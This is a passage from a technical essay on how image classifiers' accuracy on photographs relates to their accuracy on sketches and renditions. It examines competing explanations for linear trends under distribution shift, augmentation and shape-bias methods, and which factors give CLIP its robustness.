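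| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Implied share r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest caption-trained model | 15.7% | 1.1% | 0.38 |
| Strongest caption-trained model | 31.5% | 2.7% | 0.44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 12.0% | 0.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.4% | 19.7% | 0.62 |
| Swin | 83.1% | 30.3% | 0.63 |

If one line ran from chance through all five models, r would be constant. It is nearly constant for AlexNet and the stronger models, but much lower for the two weak ones. Perhaps stronger networks owe more of their advantage to cues that survive in drawings. But the weak models also learned from captions and from fewer photographs, which could also explain the difference. The assumption of independent noise is also wrong for lookalike classes such as terriers. The number of classes can explain why the intercept is negative and roughly how large it is, but I wouldn't rely on the second decimal place.

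Recht and colleagues offer a different explanation, which has an intercept even with two classes. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation v, and each network has a skill s. The network classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaged over a test set, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{v^2+1}}\right).$$

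With subscript 1 for the original test set and 2 for the new one, the trend line has

$$\text{slope}=\sqrt{\frac{v_1^2+1}{v_2^2+1}}, \qquad \text{intercept}=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_2^2+1}}.$$

Under this model, a flat line means the new pictures vary more in difficulty, and a low line means they are harder on average. If the difficulty of photographs has a spread of 1, the sketch line requires drawings to have a spread of 2.0 and to be 2.5 units harder on average. That is possible, since some sketches are careful pencil studies and others are a few strokes. But two adjustable numbers can fit almost any rising line, so the fit is not evidence for the model. Recht and colleagues themselves warn against taking the model as the true explanation.

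### Noise that changes its form

Even if Theorem 1 is the right description, a slope of 0.63 has two possible explanations. Drawings could have lost 37% of the class signal (α = 0.63, γ = 1), or they could have kept all of it while the noise grew by 59% (α = 1, γ = 1.59), perhaps because the network responds unstably to an unfamiliar kind of picture. The slope depends only on the ratio α/γ, so it can't distinguish a missing cue from unfamiliar image statistics. The same confound makes scores on silhouettes hard to interpret.

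The theorem also requires the noise to keep the same form after the shift. Suppose training images have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A classifier can do well by relying on the low-variance direction. If a shift then adds variance of 0.25 in every direction, the variance rises by a quarter in the first direction and 26-fold in the second. Classifiers that relied on the second direction lose much more accuracy than the rest, so no single slope describes them all.

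Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A line accounted for 44% of the variance in accuracy on the noisy images when the noise was equally strong in every direction, and 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs. Drawings replace smooth shading with thin, high-contrast strokes, so their covariance almost certainly differs from that of photographs. This difference would produce scatter around the sketch line even if every network used texture and shape in the same proportions.

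### Training data that reveal the shift

A model can also rise above the line through the small last term in the equation for shifted accuracy. Training on only the original images provides no information about Δ, so the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ is typically about 0.003 in the simulated setting. But the factor multiplying it, β/(γσ), is about 16. If extra training data tilted θ toward Δ enough to raise the cosine to 0.05, the classifier would gain 0.79 probit units. At 84.1% original accuracy, its shifted accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 93.2%.

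Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. Accuracy improved on the shifted distribution and fell on the original. Models with the same number of extra examples fell roughly on their own line. The term can also be negative, as when someone chooses Δ to fool a particular classifier.

In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, the training data change the slope itself. Let θ be the class direction in the training data, θ₁ and θ₂ the class directions in the two test sets, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ the ratios of signal to noise in those sets. Then

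$$\text{slope} = \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

Changing the size of the training set or the details of the training algorithm moves a model along the line, but training on different data puts it on a different line.

For example, suppose shape and texture are equally strong and perpendicular signals in photographs, drawings have only the shape signal, and the noise is the same in both. The slope is then 0.5 after training on photographs alone, 0.67 after training on an even mixture of photographs and drawings, and 1 after training on drawings alone. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that training on a mixture of two sets gives a slope between those from training on each set alone.

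This is a theoretical reason to expect that a model trained partly on drawings, as CLIP was, could sit above the line for ImageNet networks. In the formula, only the match between the training and test directions matters, so the model doesn't have to understand shape any better in general.

### When networks make the same mistakes

A straight line can arise without Gaussian clouds. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra start from the observation that better networks tend to correctly classify nearly every image that weaker ones do. They compared 66 ImageNet networks in pairs. The share of images that the weaker network got right and the stronger one got wrong was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for three-quarters of them. If two networks with 60% and 70% accuracy made mistakes independently, the share would be 18%.

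Suppose three networks have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image the previous one does. The second network gets an additional tenth of the images right, and the third gets another tenth. These two groups of images may be more or less common in a new test set. If both groups' shares change by the same factor, the three points lie exactly on a line whose slope is that factor.

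The factors needn't be exactly equal. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra found that such groups changed by factors between about 0.69 and 1.38, apart from small additive deviations. The 10-point steps then become 6.9 to 13.8 points. The middle network can be at most about 3.5 points off the line through the other two, or 5.5 with the small deviations. Networks that made independent mistakes could be off by 16 points under a shift of the same size.

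The guarantee disappears when the shift is large. The ordering of the networks still allows the first group of images to become four times as common while the second vanishes, and the three networks could then score 50%, 90% and 90%. The shift to drawings may well be of this kind. For each point gained on ImageNet, the deeper ResNet gained 2.4 points on ImageNet-R and the better training recipe only 0.1. The classes don't match exactly, but both ratios are far outside the range for ImageNetV2.

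Mania and Sra's argument explains why the points line up, but not why the slope has a particular value or why networks make such similar mistakes. They suspect that CLIP can fall off the line because its mistakes differ from those of earlier models.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that the logit scale fits the ImageNetV2 results about as well as the probit scale, so a good probit fit doesn't favor the Gaussian model over this one. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) derives an exact linear relationship between ordinary and shifted prediction errors in a regression problem, without using either scale.

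### Curves and downward slopes

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied training sets in which a cue usually, but not always, matches the class. In one, 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors. They trained 500 networks on each set and plotted accuracy on the rarer kind of picture against accuracy on the more common kind. The points formed a tight curve, which they call a "moon shape", even on probit axes. When they strengthened the link between cue and class without changing the size of the training set, the curve bent more.

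When the kind of picture was unrelated to the class, the points fell on a straight line on the probit scale. One of these datasets was two-thirds photographs and one-third cartoons from PACS. This suggests that cartoons alone don't bend the line, but these networks had trained on cartoons, unlike a network tested on drawings without having trained on any.

The two-cue example suggests where the curve comes from. If networks differ only in noise, plotting accuracy with misleading texture against accuracy with helpful texture gives a straight line with slope −0.5 on probit axes. The plot curves only if the networks also differ in how much they rely on texture. For instance, some may have learned little beyond texture, the easy cue, while others have gone on to learn shape.

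Liang and colleagues prove a theorem that links the accuracy gap between the two kinds of picture to the strength of the correlation. The theorem assumes that a cat picture has the same content whether the cat is indoors or outdoors, so the background can't mislead the classifier. The gap in the theorem comes instead from the different mix of cats and dogs in the two groups.

A line can also slope downward, as in the "always wrong" column. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such cases with the tissue images on which Miller and colleagues had seen only scatter. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more training slightly raised accuracy on images from familiar hospitals and lowered it on images from the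 new one. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the longest training runs, the points formed a vertical band and the downward slope was no longer visible. Comparing only the best published version of each architecture could hide a trade-off on drawings in the same way.

Misleading cues don't always reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose color was linked to the label, then tested them on digits with a weaker link. Accuracy on the two kinds of digits rose together when the training labels were mostly correct. When many labels were wrong and the networks memorized them, the trend turned negative. More than 400 networks trained on satellite images gave the same result, and the trend stayed positive for networks that hadn't fully memorized the wrong labels. The positive trend with mostly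 correct labels fits the two-cue example, since a weakened cue is closer to an absent one than to one that is always wrong.

Misleading cues also make accuracy on shifted data harder to predict without labels. Liang and colleagues found that Baek and colleagues' agreement method overestimates accuracy when such cues are present, presumably because networks that follow the same cue agree on the same wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that existing prediction methods fail on test sets with strong misleading cues, though they ranked models fairly well within single categories of PACS.

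### Predictions that differ

| Explanation | What sets the slope | Can the line slope downward? | Must it pass through chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds | surviving signal divided by growth in noise | no | yes |
| Two cues | share of the improvement that comes from surviving cues | yes, if a cue misleads | yes |
| Image difficulty | spread of difficulty in each test set | no | no |
| Similar mistakes | change in how common the separating images are | not under a small shift | no |

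The most direct test would run many networks on three versions of the same photographs: one with texture removed, one with texture randomized, and one with the texture of a wrong class. If cues determine the slope, it should be positive with texture removed, lower with texture randomized, and lowest with the wrong texture. In that last version it might even be negative, which the difficulty model can't produce.

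The two-cue explanation also predicts that networks that keep more of their accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' smoothing test will be above the line, meaning they do better on sketches than other networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. If they don't, the explanation is doubtful.

Photographic negatives could help separate the effects of missing cues from those of unfamiliar image statistics, because they keep the contours and the pattern of the texture but look unlike anything in the training set. If the line were as flat for negatives as for sketches, that would mean it can flatten without the loss of texture.

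Testing Mania and Sra's explanation requires no new pictures. One would record which sketches each existing network classifies correctly, then check whether stronger networks still get right the sketches that weaker ones do. If they do and the points scatter anyway, the shift must have changed some of the groups of images that separate stronger networks from weaker ones far more than others. The next step would be to see which drawings are in the groups that changed most.

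## Can a model trained only on photographs be lifted above the line?

If a network's place relative to the line depends on which cues it uses, researchers should be able to lift it by changing how it learns from the same photographs. Several methods do this. The best raises ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 11 points on renditions and more than 8 on sketches, with almost no loss on photographs. The network still misclassifies more than half of the renditions and two-thirds of the sketches.

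### Repainting the photographs

The most direct method is to train on Stylized-ImageNet. Its random brushwork doesn't predict the labels, so the network has to learn from what the repainting preserves. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% this way, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on stylized and ordinary photographs together restored accuracy to 74.59%, and further training on ordinary photographs alone raised it to 76.72%, slightly above the standard network.

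Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the same networks on drawings:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% | 37.1% |
| Stylized only | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% | 90.9% |
| Both | 74.6% | 41.6% | 29.7% | 91.0% |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 38.9% | 26.9% | 45.0% |

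Training on both kinds of picture keeps nearly all of the gain on sketches and lowers accuracy on photographs by only 1.6 points. The last step, however, halves the gains on renditions and sketches and cuts accuracy on stylized pictures from 91% to 45%, apparently because training shifts the network back toward texture once texture is useful again. As a result, the network that beats the standard one on photographs is not the one that does best on drawings.

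One could object that this method doesn't train only on photographs, because its styles come from paintings. Although the network is never trained on a painting of a cat, it is trained on a great deal of brushwork, which could help it classify the paintings in ImageNet-R. Methods that use no art can test this objection.

### Penalizing what a single patch reveals

Wang and colleagues kept the same training photographs but changed the training objective. Their method, patch-wise adversarial regularization, attaches a small side classifier to an early layer of the network. At each position, this classifier is trained to predict the object's class using only the features computed from one small patch. The early layer is trained to make those predictions fail, while the network as a whole is still trained to classify the image correctly.

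Write g for the early layer, f for the rest of the network and h for the side classifier. With ℓ as the loss, which is large when a prediction is bad, the network minimizes

$$\ell\big(f(g(x)),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(g(x)_i),y\big),$$

where i runs over the N positions in the layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign rewards the early layer for a high side-classifier loss. Meanwhile h keeps adjusting to lower that loss, so the early layer can't win just by fooling an outdated opponent. If no single patch gives the class away, later layers have to combine several patches.

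Training an already trained AlexNet for five more passes through ImageNet with this penalty raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 12.04% to 13.06%. The gain is small but not due to chance, since the new network was right on 1,617 (60%) of the 2,715 sketches that only one of the two networks classified correctly. It recognized a stethoscope that the original had classified as a hook, but it also labeled some keyboards with missing keys as crossword puzzles.

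A more powerful side classifier, a wider patch and a later layer all did slightly worse than the original method, scoring between 12.66% and 12.87%. This suggests that the gain isn't small just because a weak side classifier is easy to defeat without giving up much texture. Adding extra image distortions to the original method raised its score to 14.94%, a larger improvement than the penalty had produced.

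The same study also tested photographic negatives. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 92% to 62.8% with inverted colors, and to 87.7% in greyscale. Misleading colors may explain part of the drop on negatives, but a network can apparently lose a lot of accuracy even when outline and texture pattern are intact. The best version of the penalty recovered about five percentage points.

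### Random filters

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, randomized texture without using paintings. They passed photographs through a filter with random weights before feeding them to the network, and drew new weights each time.

The filter covers a square of k by k pixels, with k chosen at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each color value in the new picture is a weighted sum of the 3k² values in that square, k² from each of the original's three color channels. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the new picture's contrast close to the original's on average.

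Because the same filter applies to the whole picture, two patches of the same fur still look alike afterwards, and the border between fur and sofa usually remains visible. The fur's appearance changes from one filter to the next. A filter of size 1 only recolors the picture, while a filter of size 7 also scrambles details smaller than about seven pixels.

The version that did best on sketches leaves half the pictures unfiltered. Training also includes a consistency penalty, which grows as the network's predictions for three differently processed copies of each photograph move away from their average.

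Random filters raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 10.28% to 18.09%. The baseline is lower than the 12.04% of Wang and colleagues because this AlexNet was trained separately, but the gain of 7.8 points is far larger than that difference. An AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose textures come from paintings, scored 17.62%. Random filters did as well as paintings, which suggests that the benefit on sketches comes from making texture unreliable rather than from exposure to art.

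Some of the benefit probably comes from making color unreliable. Xu and colleagues also trained on the photos, paintings and cartoons of PACS and tested on its sketches. Ordinary training gave 55.3% accuracy, random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation gave 62.4%, and random filters with the consistency penalty gave about 72%. Color and contrast changes alone gave more than two-fifths of the random filters' improvement, although the baseline varied by several points between runs. When photos were left out of training and used for testing, the same random filters lowered accuracy from 86.8% to about 82%.

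### AugMix, DeepAugment and the misleading gap

Data augmentation alters training pictures while keeping their labels. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of color levels, and blends the results with the original. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, sends each photograph through a network built to compress images or one built to sharpen them. It damages these networks, for example by setting some weights to zero or flipping their signs, so they return a recognizable but strangely distorted photograph. The classifier then trains on the distorted and the clean versions.

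These are the error rates of ResNet-50 on photographs and renditions of the same 200 classes:

| Training | Error, photographs | Error, renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
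| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

Of these networks, the adversarially trained one has the smallest gap between its error on photographs and its error on renditions, but the highest error on both. Its gap is small only because adversarial training made it so much worse at photographs. A network that guessed at random would have no gap. DeepAugment with AugMix has nearly the same gap, but it classifies 46.8% of the renditions correctly, compared with 31.4% for adversarial training.

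Effective robustness can be misleading in a similar way. Among models without extra training data, Taori and colleagues found the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, 22.7 points, in an adversarially trained network with added layers that suppress noise in its features. Its relative robustness was only 5.7 points. If the comparison network lay on the line, the other 17 points came from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on photographs, which reduced its expected accuracy on renditions.

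Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy on renditions. The network in the table was trained to withstand changes of up to 4 of the 255 brightness levels in each pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper tested another ResNet-50 trained against changes of the same size, and it got 38.9% of the renditions right, compared with 36.2% for the standard network. It also got 63.9% on ImageNet photographs, compared with 53.8% for the network in the table, so a poor training run may explain much of the latter's loss of accuracy on renditions.

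Part of AugMix's five-point gain on renditions is expected from its better accuracy on photographs. It cut the error on photographs by 0.8 points, and on these 200 classes an ordinary improvement of that size goes with a gain of roughly 1.4 to 3.8 points on renditions. That leaves between one and four points as a real departure from the line. DeepAugment with AugMix was slightly worse than the standard network on photographs, so better accuracy there can't explain why it is 10.2 points above Taori and colleagues' line.

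Self-attention modules, which let a network relate distant parts of an image and so might encourage it to use overall shape, have had mixed results on renditions. One such module, CBAM, lowered the error on renditions by 0.7 points, less than it did on photographs. Another, added to three larger networks, lowered their error on photographs by 0.2 to 0.9 points but raised it on renditions by 0.3 to 1.6. Evidently, being able to combine distant parts doesn't make a network do so in the way drawings require, as long as training on photographs rewards something else.

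DeepAugment doesn't need a trained image-processing network either. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced its two networks with a single untrained one with random weights, the error on renditions was 57.6%, almost the same as before. Like the random filters, this version adds no information about how people draw.

### Do gains on artificial distortions carry over?

Taori and colleagues compared *synthetic* shifts, in which software alters existing photographs, with *natural* ones, which consist of unmodified pictures. Across their models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, had a correlation of only about 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, and about zero with robustness to adversarial changes. They concluded that methods designed to make networks robust gave "little to no improvement" on the natural shifts then available. The main exception was training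 on larger and more varied collections of images.

ImageNet-R counts as a natural shift because people made its pictures, and augmentation clearly helps on it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, called this clear evidence against the idea that such methods can't help with natural shifts. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on those from 58.7% to 51.7%.

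Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own tests. They confirmed the large gain on renditions but found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues also found limits when they trained networks on storefronts in North America and tested them on storefronts in France. The standard network's error was 56.7%, and networks trained with four kinds of augmentation had errors between 55.4% and 59.3%. On clothing photographed at different sizes and angles, augmentation improved accuracy no more than its effect on pictures like those used in training would predict.

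Both sets of results make sense if we ask which cues a shift changes, instead of whether software or people produced it. In the two-cue example from the previous section, take one network with a shape margin of 0.5 and a texture margin of 1.5, and another with 1.25 and 0.75. Both get 97.7% of the photographs right. Now suppose that new photographs weaken both cues by a tenth:

| Network | Original photographs | New photographs | Texture absent |
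|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on texture | 97.7% | 96.4% | 69.1% |
| Relies on shape | 97.7% | 96.4% | 89.4% |

The second network is 20 points ahead on pictures without texture, but it has no advantage and no effective robustness on the new photographs. An augmentation that moves a network from the first row to the second would therefore look very effective in tests on drawings and useless in tests on ImageNetV2. Randomizing texture also offers little help with French storefronts, because they differ in their architecture.

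The correlations also fit this account. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R across all the specially trained or modified models, but 0.76 when they left out adversarially trained networks and those with extra data. Among the remaining models, a synthetic test is a fairly good guide to performance on renditions. Their broader warning still holds, because a network that does well on renditions need not do better on ordinary photographs from a new source.

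### Does a higher shape bias cause the gains?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness of their networks trained on stylized images to a shape-based representation. If they were right, shape bias should predict accuracy on drawings regardless of the training method. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this with 48 networks, all standard ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so that differences in architecture or extra data could not affect the comparison.

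This table shows some of them. The last column gives each network's approximate distance, in points, from the probit line for sketches fitted earlier to six ImageNet networks. That line is least certain at low ImageNet accuracy.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Distance from sketch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 0.17 | 80.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% | 0 |
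| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% | −1 |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 77.5% | 41.0% | 28.5% | +2 |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 76.7% | 42.3% | 29.5% | +4 |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.45 | 72.0% | 41.0% | 24.5% | +2 |
| Noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 46.8% | 32.6% | +7 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5% | 34.8% | 18.6% | +4 |
| Stylized only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% | +13 |

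Shape bias alone is not enough to predict accuracy on drawings. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has almost the same shape bias as one trained with noise, but scores 12.6 points higher on sketches. In adversarial training, shape bias keeps rising as the attacks get stronger, while accuracy on drawings rises at first and then falls. The newer PyTorch recipe slightly lowers shape bias but still gains more than four points on sketches, about what its higher ImageNet accuracy would predict.

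The distance from the line follows shape bias more closely than accuracy does, at least in the rows without noise or adversarial training. Part of this pattern is an artifact of lower accuracy on photographs. Stylized training alone raised sketch accuracy by 6 points, but lowered ImageNet accuracy so much that the sketch accuracy predicted by the line fell by 8 points. That drop accounts for more than half of the network's rise relative to the line.

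Shape bias has a similar weakness because it is a ratio, so a network can raise it by getting worse at texture as well as by getting better at shape. Cutting the two-cue network's texture margin from 1.5 to 0.3, while keeping its shape margin at 0.5, makes it follow shape when the cues conflict, so its shape bias jumps. Its accuracy on photographs falls from 97.7% to 78.8%, and its accuracy without texture stays at 69.1%. Recognizing a drawing depends on recognizing its shape, so getting worse at texture doesn't help.

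A cleaner test comes from three of the 48 networks. Their training pictures included photographs repainted with the texture of another class. One network learned to name the class of the shape, one the class of the texture, and one learned to divide its answer between the two:

| Label for the repainted pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.20 | 75.3% | 36.8% | 24.3% |
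| Shape | 0.28 | 76.2% | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Both | 0.26 | 76.9% | 40.8% | 28.4% |

The pictures behind the first two rows were made the same way, so familiarity with odd-looking images can't easily explain the difference between them. Learning to name the shape added 3.6 points on sketches, which is good evidence that better use of shape causes some of the gain. But the network that learned both shape and texture did at least as well on drawings with a slightly lower shape bias, and it was the best of the three on photographs. Teaching a network about shape seems to help, but training it to ignore texture adds nothing here.

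Other experiments also suggest that raising shape bias does not necessarily improve accuracy on sketches. When Xu and colleagues blended the filtered pictures with the originals, AlexNet's shape bias reached 54.9%, compared with 48.2% without blending, but its accuracy on sketches was lower (16.9% against 18.1%). Sawada and colleagues tried to make a trained network favor shape by spreading out its pooling layers, which summarize neighboring features. Accuracy on dog breeds dropped 12.8 points, as expected if the network lost fine texture. Accuracy on sketches also fell, by 0.9 points, though on 2,000 sketches that could be chance.

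*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested the components of stylized training separately on 20 ImageNet classes. Some networks trained on edge maps, which have shape but little texture, and others on edge maps repainted in the style of paintings. Gavrikov and Keuper cite the study as a counterexample because it found a way to raise shape bias without improving robustness to corruptions. That result concerns noise and blur, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on drawings, where there is more reason to expect shape bias to help.

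"Shape" in these scores also probably does not mean the overall form of an object. Blurring a picture removes fine texture and leaves the overall form, so a network that relied on that form should tolerate blur well. But in tests by Geirhos and colleagues, blur was the only distortion that stylized training made the network more vulnerable to. When Gavrikov and Keuper removed fine detail, the stylized network kept 56% of its accuracy on average, compared with 63% for the standard one. Stylized training may mainly teach a network to use sharp local contours, which would help with line drawings but be useless on a blurred photograph.

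Measurements of shape bias are somewhat noisy. Kim and colleagues point out that several categories in the cue-conflict test, such as boat and car, have plain metal surfaces that hardly identify them. Small differences in shape bias between networks therefore mean little, but a difference like that between 0.21 and 0.81 is far too large to be explained by this noise.

### Newer attempts

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks guided by language during ordinary supervised training chose shape much more often than standard networks did on cue-conflict pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As the 48 ResNets show, a shift toward shape doesn't guarantee better accuracy on drawings.

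*Separators in Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining for Vision Mamba* (2026) compares two ways of pretraining a network to predict parts of an image in sequence, before final training on ImageNet. The new method added 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and 0.7 on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 0.2 on ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 accuracy closely follows ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so the network probably gained little on photographs, and most of the improvement on renditions would then be a rise above the line. That rise is small compared with those from DeepAugment and AugMix.

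Of the 48 ResNets, the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest accuracy on both renditions and sketches. Its 32.6% on sketches nearly equals the 33.2% of the CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, but it scores 75.8% on ImageNet and the CLIP model only 57.9%. The augmented network is therefore about 7 points above the sketch line, and the CLIP model is about 17 points above it.

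## Which ingredient of CLIP lifts it above the line?

The best CLIP model that Radford and colleagues tested gets 76.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs right without having used any of ImageNet's labels. ResNet-101, which trained on those labels, gets the same score. Yet CLIP does better on all of these shifted test sets:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
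| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |

The lines fitted earlier to six ImageNet networks predict 25.4% on sketches and 38.2% on renditions at this ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-101 is therefore ordinary in this respect, so the differences are good estimates of CLIP's effective robustness.

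The 51-point gap on ImageNet-R may slightly overestimate CLIP's advantage in robustness, because the 76.2% accuracy covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zero-shot CLIP is weak at very fine distinctions, such as those between flower species or car models, so it could be better than ResNet-101 at photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

CLIP differs from ResNet-101 in many ways. Fang and colleagues tested five of them as possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own text rather than the texts of other images. They left out the architecture because Radford and colleagues had already found that it made no difference to CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* supports this finding. With every image encoder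 it compared, models trained on web images and captions were the most robust, and those trained on ImageNet's own photographs were not robust.

### The same photographs, with labels or with captions

Isolating the effect of language requires photographs that have both a class label and a natural caption. Fang and colleagues created such a collection, ImageNet-Captions, from the 463,622 ImageNet photographs whose Flickr text they had recovered. Each photograph has a title, a description and tags. One from the class "payphone", for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The class name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of the photographs.

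They then trained CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder in two ways. One version learned from the captions, with a text encoder and the contrastive loss. The other had an ordinary final layer and learned from the labels. These are some of the results:

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the photographs | 29.3% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Captions | 31.5% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
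| Labels, 40% of the photographs | 33.8% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| Captions, with CLIP's own text encoder | 38.3% | 15.5% | 5.0% |
| Labels, 60% of the photographs | 41.2% | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| Labels, all photographs | 48.7% | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| "A photo of a ..." as the caption | 50.5% | 17.4% | 7.5% |

Models learn ImageNet's classes much less efficiently from captions than from labels, so the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on fewer photographs. A classifier trained on 30% of the photographs has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as the caption-trained model. It does equally well on renditions and slightly better on sketches, so training on captions gave no advantage on either.

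An advantage as large as CLIP's would probably be visible even at such low accuracy. The smallest CLIP model mentioned so far gets 57.9% on ImageNet and 33.2% on sketches, and the largest gets 76.2% and 60.2%. Extending a probit line through those two points down to 31.5% on ImageNet gives about 9% on sketches. That is a rough extrapolation from two models, but it is far above the caption-trained model's 2.7%.

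The original CLIP learned language from 400 million captions, while the new model had only half a million, which could explain the difference. To test this, Fang and colleagues gave the new model the original CLIP's trained text encoder, froze it and trained only the image encoder. Accuracy rose to 38.3% on ImageNet, 15.5% on renditions and 5.0% on sketches. Interpolating between the classifiers trained on 40% and 60% of the photographs gives 15.3% on renditions and 6.2% on sketches at the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's text encoder therefore made the model more accurate overall but did not lift it above the classifiers.

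The last row helps isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because its captions contain only the class name in a fixed phrase and so carry the same information as the labels. The contrastively trained model beat the classifier by 1.8 points on photographs but was 4.2 points worse on renditions and 3.3 points worse on sketches. Fang and colleagues also found little or no effective robustness in ImageNet-trained versions of contrastive methods that use no text, such as SimCLR. They found somewhat more in MAE, which isn't contrastive and learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, though still much less than CLIP has. They don't know why.

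These controls rule out captions and the contrastive loss as sufficient causes. They don't show whether captions help when the training images are more varied. For instance, captions could help the model learn that a photograph and a cartoon both show a cat, but ImageNet has hardly any cartoons.

Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness "almost exclusively" is slightly too strong, even for their own models. Adding random crops and flips to the label-trained classifier's training raised its ImageNet accuracy from 48.7% to 54.3% but lowered its accuracy on renditions from 21.6% to 20.8%. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that random crops make networks rely more on texture. How a network trains on a given set of photographs can move it relative to the line, but by much less than CLIP's 35 points.

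### The wording of the prompts

The wording of the class descriptions affects zero-shot CLIP's accuracy. In over a hundred experiments, Fang and colleagues varied the phrases around the class names, in some cases using random words, as well as the number of phrases, the source of the names and the number of synonyms. A few changes raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate on photographs. Mixing in the answers of a random classifier had the same effect.

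Suppose, for example, that ResNet-101 guessed at random on half of all images. Its accuracy would fall to 38.1% on ImageNet and 12.6% on sketches. The line predicts 9.7% on sketches for a model with 38.1% on ImageNet, so the network would now be about 3 points above the line, even though it had lost half its correct answers on both sets.

Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP with class names written for each test set instead of ImageNet's names. This raised average effective robustness across seven test sets by about 5 points. Accuracy rose by 26.9 points on one set of video frames, whose classes are much broader than ImageNet's. The change made no difference on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, which use ImageNet's classes, so it doesn't explain CLIP's advantage on drawings.

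### Learning from the pictures alone

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues took YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images with English text, and removed nearly all the language. CLIP training on the original collection does produce effective robustness.

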